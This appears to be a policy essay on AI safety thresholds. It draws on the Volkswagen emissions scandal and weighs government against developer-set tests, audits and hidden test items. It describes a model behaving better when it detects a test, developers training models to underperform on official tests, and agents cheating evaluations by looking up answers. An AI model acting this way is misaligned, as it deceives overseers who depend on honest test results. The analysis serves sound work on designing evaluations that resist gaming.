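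In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The EPA later said Volkswagen's diesels emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained software that reduced emissions during official tests. The cars it sold in the United States had been passing those tests since the 2009 model year.

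Illegal software was only part of the problem. Also in 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the American measurements, reported that on the road 15 modern diesel cars emitted an average of about seven times the European limit. Some manufacturers, for example, turned down their emission controls in cool weather, citing a legal exception meant to protect the engine. A company can thus do well on a fixed test and badly in ordinary use while believing it has obeyed the law.

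Regulators kept the numerical limits and made the tests harder to predict. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it might also test any car under other conditions expected in normal driving. From September 2017, the European Union required new types of car to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Traffic, hills and weather make every drive different, so software can't recognise a set pattern. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine their makers up to €30,000 per car.

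Because road conditions vary and portable instruments are less exact, the EU at first let new types of diesel car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre in the road test, or 168 milligrams. It later cut the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. Even the 168-milligram limit was much stricter in practice than a limit of 80 that cars met only in the laboratory. An AI regulator that replaced a predictable test with a more realistic one might reasonably accept a similar margin at first, if it published the margin and a date for reducing it.

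Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to cheat emissions tests. An AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test without anyone having asked it to, so even an honest developer could be misled. The remedy used for cars, measuring the product in use, also applies to AI. Regulators could change the tasks without notice and compare a model's test results with what monitors record once customers or the company's own staff are using it.

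Outsiders would find this harder with AI than the West Virginia team did with cars. Anyone can obtain a car, and testers can compare the grams of nitrogen oxides it emits in the laboratory and on the road. The team's instruments also measured the harmful substance itself, whereas an AI test measures an ability that might lead to harm. Independent testers can buy access to a released model, but unless the developer or the law gives them further access, they can't examine a model used only internally or see what a released model would do without its filters.

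AI regulators would also have less time to investigate. Volkswagen admitted its cheating to regulators about 16 months after the West Virginia measurements were published, and most of the cars were still on the road, so the company could repair them or buy them back. An AI developer would have replaced its model before an investigation that slow was finished, so regulators would need to start checking how a model behaves in real use as soon as the company's own staff begin working with it.

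## The risks of central specification and ways to reduce them

Regulators of banks, aircraft and cars had decades to build up staff, instruments and legal precedents. A government that set a single official threshold for AI now would start with much less. Critics fear it would know too little, choose a poor measure or abuse its power, though developers' own thresholds have some of the same flaws.

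### What a regulator can know

Developers know their own models best and can pay testers more than governments do. A regulator that can't tell a good test from a poor one will either copy what developers propose or set a threshold that misses the danger.

In the United States, the obvious candidate is CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its fiscal 2026 budget was $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million by including a $10 million loan spread over two years. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, reports a much larger budget.

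| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Proposed or announced increase | $20 million a year under a House bill | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Power to regulate developers | None | None |

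The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a centre able to deal with extreme risks would cost at least $155 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even with the bill's $20 million, CAISI would have less than a third of the lower yearly figure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

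The documents that companies release with their models are the closest thing to a published comparison of government and company test results. Transformer reports that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. A government laboratory with money and early access can evidently find problems that matter. But companies decide what these documents include, so the documents are a poor guide to how much CAISI found or how much the developers' own staff had already fixed.

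Lack of knowledge is therefore a strong reason not to let a regulator of CAISI's present size write detailed tests. It is a weak argument against government-set thresholds in general, because deciding how much risk the public should bear takes little knowledge of any particular model. Developers can also misjudge their own models, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

### Rules that outlast their measure

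A rule written early can keep a poor measure in place even after most people know it is poor. Companies organise their compliance around the measure, auditors learn to check it, and a firm that has just paid to comply has reason to resist a change that would make it pay again. The EU's compute threshold, which lawmakers chose in 2023, was still in force in September 2026, although governments and experts had asked for a change.

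A capability test written into law in 2023 might have aged even worse. A written quiz would have been a natural way to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but Anthropic's models now pass most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge. A law based on such a quiz would put nearly every new frontier model in the same category, even if some were much more dangerous than others.

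This objection applies to fixing the measure in a statute, but a government can set thresholds without doing that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A regulator could treat a test cutoff the same way. For example, the cutoff might be valid only while the best models score below 80 per cent, after which the regulator would have 90 days to replace the test. Unlike an expiry date, this condition would take effect whenever models reached that score.

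Developers can replace a poor measure faster than governments can, but they don't always do so. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, but acknowledged only after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 that the document no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

### Training to the official test

When permission to sell a model depends on a test score, the company has a reason to lower the score without reducing the danger. It could train the model to fail the kinds of tasks in the official test, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to emit less during laboratory tests.

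This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a test wrongly passes one dangerous model in ten, and a company tests up to ten equally dangerous versions, changing the model after each failure. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The company may believe it has fixed the problem when it has only found a version that the test wrongly passes.

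AI agents can also distort results by cheating. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists a CAISI research blog post about cheating on agent evaluations. For example, an agent asked to find a software flaw might look up a published answer and so appear more skilled than it is. In a safety test, an inflated score would lead to unnecessary safeguards. A score that is too low is more dangerous, and developers have an incentive to produce one when there is an official cutoff.

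Gaming is mainly a risk when there is a single fixed test that everyone can see beforehand. The risk is worse with developer-set thresholds, because a company that writes its own test can choose an easier one or raise the cutoff.

### One mistake for everyone

If every company relies on the same official test and that test misses a danger, every company will miss it. If companies use different tests, the tests might not all miss it. Suppose five companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and any given test has a 10 per cent chance of missing it, independently of the others. The chance that all five companies miss it is 10 per cent if they share one test, and 1 in 100,000 if each uses a different one.

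| | One official test | Five separate company tests | Official test plus each company's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five models pass | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that at least one passes | 10% | 41% | 4% |

Separate tests almost eliminate the chance that all five models pass, but they quadruple the chance that at least one does. One dangerous model may be enough for a biological attack, so the official test alone would protect people better than the five company tests. Separate tests help more when the damage grows with the number of dangerous models, or when the other companies can learn from one company's discovery. Using both kinds of test is best in this example.

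Real company tests are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because developers hire from the same small group of experts and read each other's frameworks. The older frameworks all neglected what models might do before release. Differences between frameworks have prevented other shared gaps, though. For example, OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic does not. The risk of shared error therefore justifies keeping company tests alongside an official one, but it is a poor reason to go without the official test.

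### Rules that suit large companies

The fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million yearly audit would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion a year, but 10 per cent at one that earns $50 million. Large companies can also afford to draft bills, as Anthropic did, and officials often consult them first. The White House briefed the biggest developers on its cyber framework and largely left out smaller ones.

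Regulators also depend on the industry for staff and access. The UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. That experience probably helps the institute find flaws that other officials would miss. But the institute has no regulatory powers and gets early access to models by collaborating with companies, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A legal right to test models would reduce that dependence.

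Governments may accept more direct help too. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The government will rely on two companies whose models its own institute tests, although the laboratory is not a regulator.

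Any government rule carries some risk of capture. Legislators can reduce that risk by exempting small firms that don't build dangerous models, drafting rules in public and funding tests with taxes. Under developer-set thresholds, a company has no regulator to capture because it already writes its own rule, but it can't impose that rule on its competitors the way a captured regulator can.

### Approval powers and political pressure

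The US government pressured particular developers several times in 2026. The longest dispute began in February, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to back down over concerns that its products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The label lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and bar them from defence work.

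Courts have disagreed about whether this was an abuse. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government. Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule.

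The appeals court's majority accepted that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing authorised national security work. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

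Anthropic lost government business for keeping limits on how customers could use its models. The dispute was about how the military could use a product it had bought and involved no safety threshold, but officials who controlled safety thresholds could put similar pressure on a developer to loosen a safeguard.

The June export ban on Anthropic's two newest models concerned releases. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic disabled it, but the results apparently had little effect. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models (The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models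 lifted by US Commerce Department*). Those commitments are reasonable, but with its best products offline, Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse any condition. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose own release the government had limited, accepted the case for extensive testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The White House has also intervened in CAISI itself. In April it removed the new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says the removal was attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics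 worry officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

Political misuse is the most serious of these objections to government-set thresholds themselves, because any authority able to block a dangerous model could also block one made by a company it dislikes. Yet officials took all these actions without a statutory AI threshold, using powers over purchasing, exports and appointments. Leaving thresholds to developers did not protect Anthropic. A published threshold, with written reasons and a quick appeal, would make unequal treatment easier to prove. The appeal would need to be quick because the Pentagon case was still unresolved nine months after it began. A law that defined CAISI's role would also make it harder for a president to sideline its scientists.

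### A legal minimum

Several designs would keep a public threshold while reducing these risks. The simplest is a legal minimum that lets developers set stricter thresholds. If the law required safeguards once a model raised a novice's success rate to 1.5 times the unaided rate, a cautious company could apply them at 1.2 times. Companies could also add tests for dangers that the official test missed, which would limit errors shared across companies and let practice improve before the law changed.

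A government-set minimum can become the standard that everyone follows, because a company that exceeds it bears the whole cost while its competitors can truthfully say that they comply with the law. The Pentagon dispute suggests that a powerful customer may also object to a developer's stricter rule. Legislators could forbid officials to penalise a developer for safeguards above the minimum, with narrow exceptions for military contracts.

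### Broad principles and technical standards

Lawmakers can also state a principle and leave the details to a technical standard that experts update. For example, the law might forbid the release of a model that raises the risk of a biological attack by more than a set amount. A standards body would then choose the laboratory trial and the cutoff, and could replace both without a new statute. Schuett and colleagues consider nine safety practices, including evaluations and the protection of model weights, and ask how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it.

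This reduces lock-in, but it moves much of the power to whoever writes the standard. In the biological example, raising the cutoff from 1.5 to 3 could change the outcome for many models without any change to the law. Unlike members of the public, large companies can send engineers to every committee meeting.

Some of the UK institute's new funding is for developing technical standards, which would keep part of that work in government. In the United States, by contrast, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would have plenty of expertise, but the companies bound by the standards would control them. An elected legislature or a regulator would still need the power to reject a weak standard.

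### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that the government require developers to buy oversight from a private regulator, and license several regulators so that developers have a choice. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government sets the goals and the private regulators devise the methods, such as tests, monitoring hardware or complaint procedures.

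If the limit on added biological risk were 1 in 10,000, one regulator might rely on laboratory trials and another on monitoring what customers ask. Every licensed regulator would have to meet the same public goal, so in theory they would compete on price and efficiency, not by treating developers more leniently. Competition could produce better tests than a single office would, and one regulator's mistaken method would not necessarily mislead the whole industry.

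The design works only if the government can tell whether a regulator has met its goal. *Regulatory Markets* gives the example of banking, where officials could set numerical targets for consumers' access to credit and count the results. But a catastrophe may not happen for decades, even under a careless regulator. Until then, that regulator would look as successful as a strict one and probably charge less.

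Private regulators would also have few customers. With five frontier developers and three private regulators, losing one client could cost a regulator half its income. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market, questions whether new regulators could survive or avoid being bought by AI companies. It recommends that governments reward private regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected, and warns against paying them only for violations they catch. But the government would have to discover what they missed, so it would still need capable testers of its own.

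### Independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine a company's claims using confidential information, such as training records, model internals and staff interviews. The auditors would cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of models, and would choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company preferred. They could therefore notice a badly chosen threshold.

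The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches current best practice and is the recommended starting point for frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for leading companies, gives auditors more access and lets them rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at Level 4, so even a good audit today depends partly on the company's honesty.

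An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or its software. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring, and with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents.

How auditors are paid is another weak point, as it is for FRONTIER's verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues suggest remedies such as standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and other ways of paying for audits. They also want a non-profit body to oversee auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if audits became common. But the proposal includes more supervision of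 auditors than most existing AI laws provide.

### Hidden test items under public criteria

A regulator can publish the ability it is testing for, the scoring method and the cutoff, while keeping the tasks secret so that developers can't train a model to fail particular questions. If a model solved 40 per cent of a published set of tasks but 60 per cent of an equally difficult hidden set, the regulator would have grounds to investigate.

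The hidden set must be large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would score at least 60 per cent on a set of 25 tasks about 3 per cent of the time, but on a set of 100 tasks less than 0.01 per cent of the time.

Secrecy also makes the regulator's own mistakes harder to find. A flawed task could cause a safe model to fail, and the developer couldn't easily challenge a task it had never seen. The test may not stay secret either. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer's logs may record every task. A regulator could use each set of tasks once and then publish it, so outsiders could check whether the tasks were fair and matched the public criteria. It could also run the most sensitive tests on its own secure computers. Both remedies cost money, and somebody must keep writing new tasks as difficult as the old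 ones.
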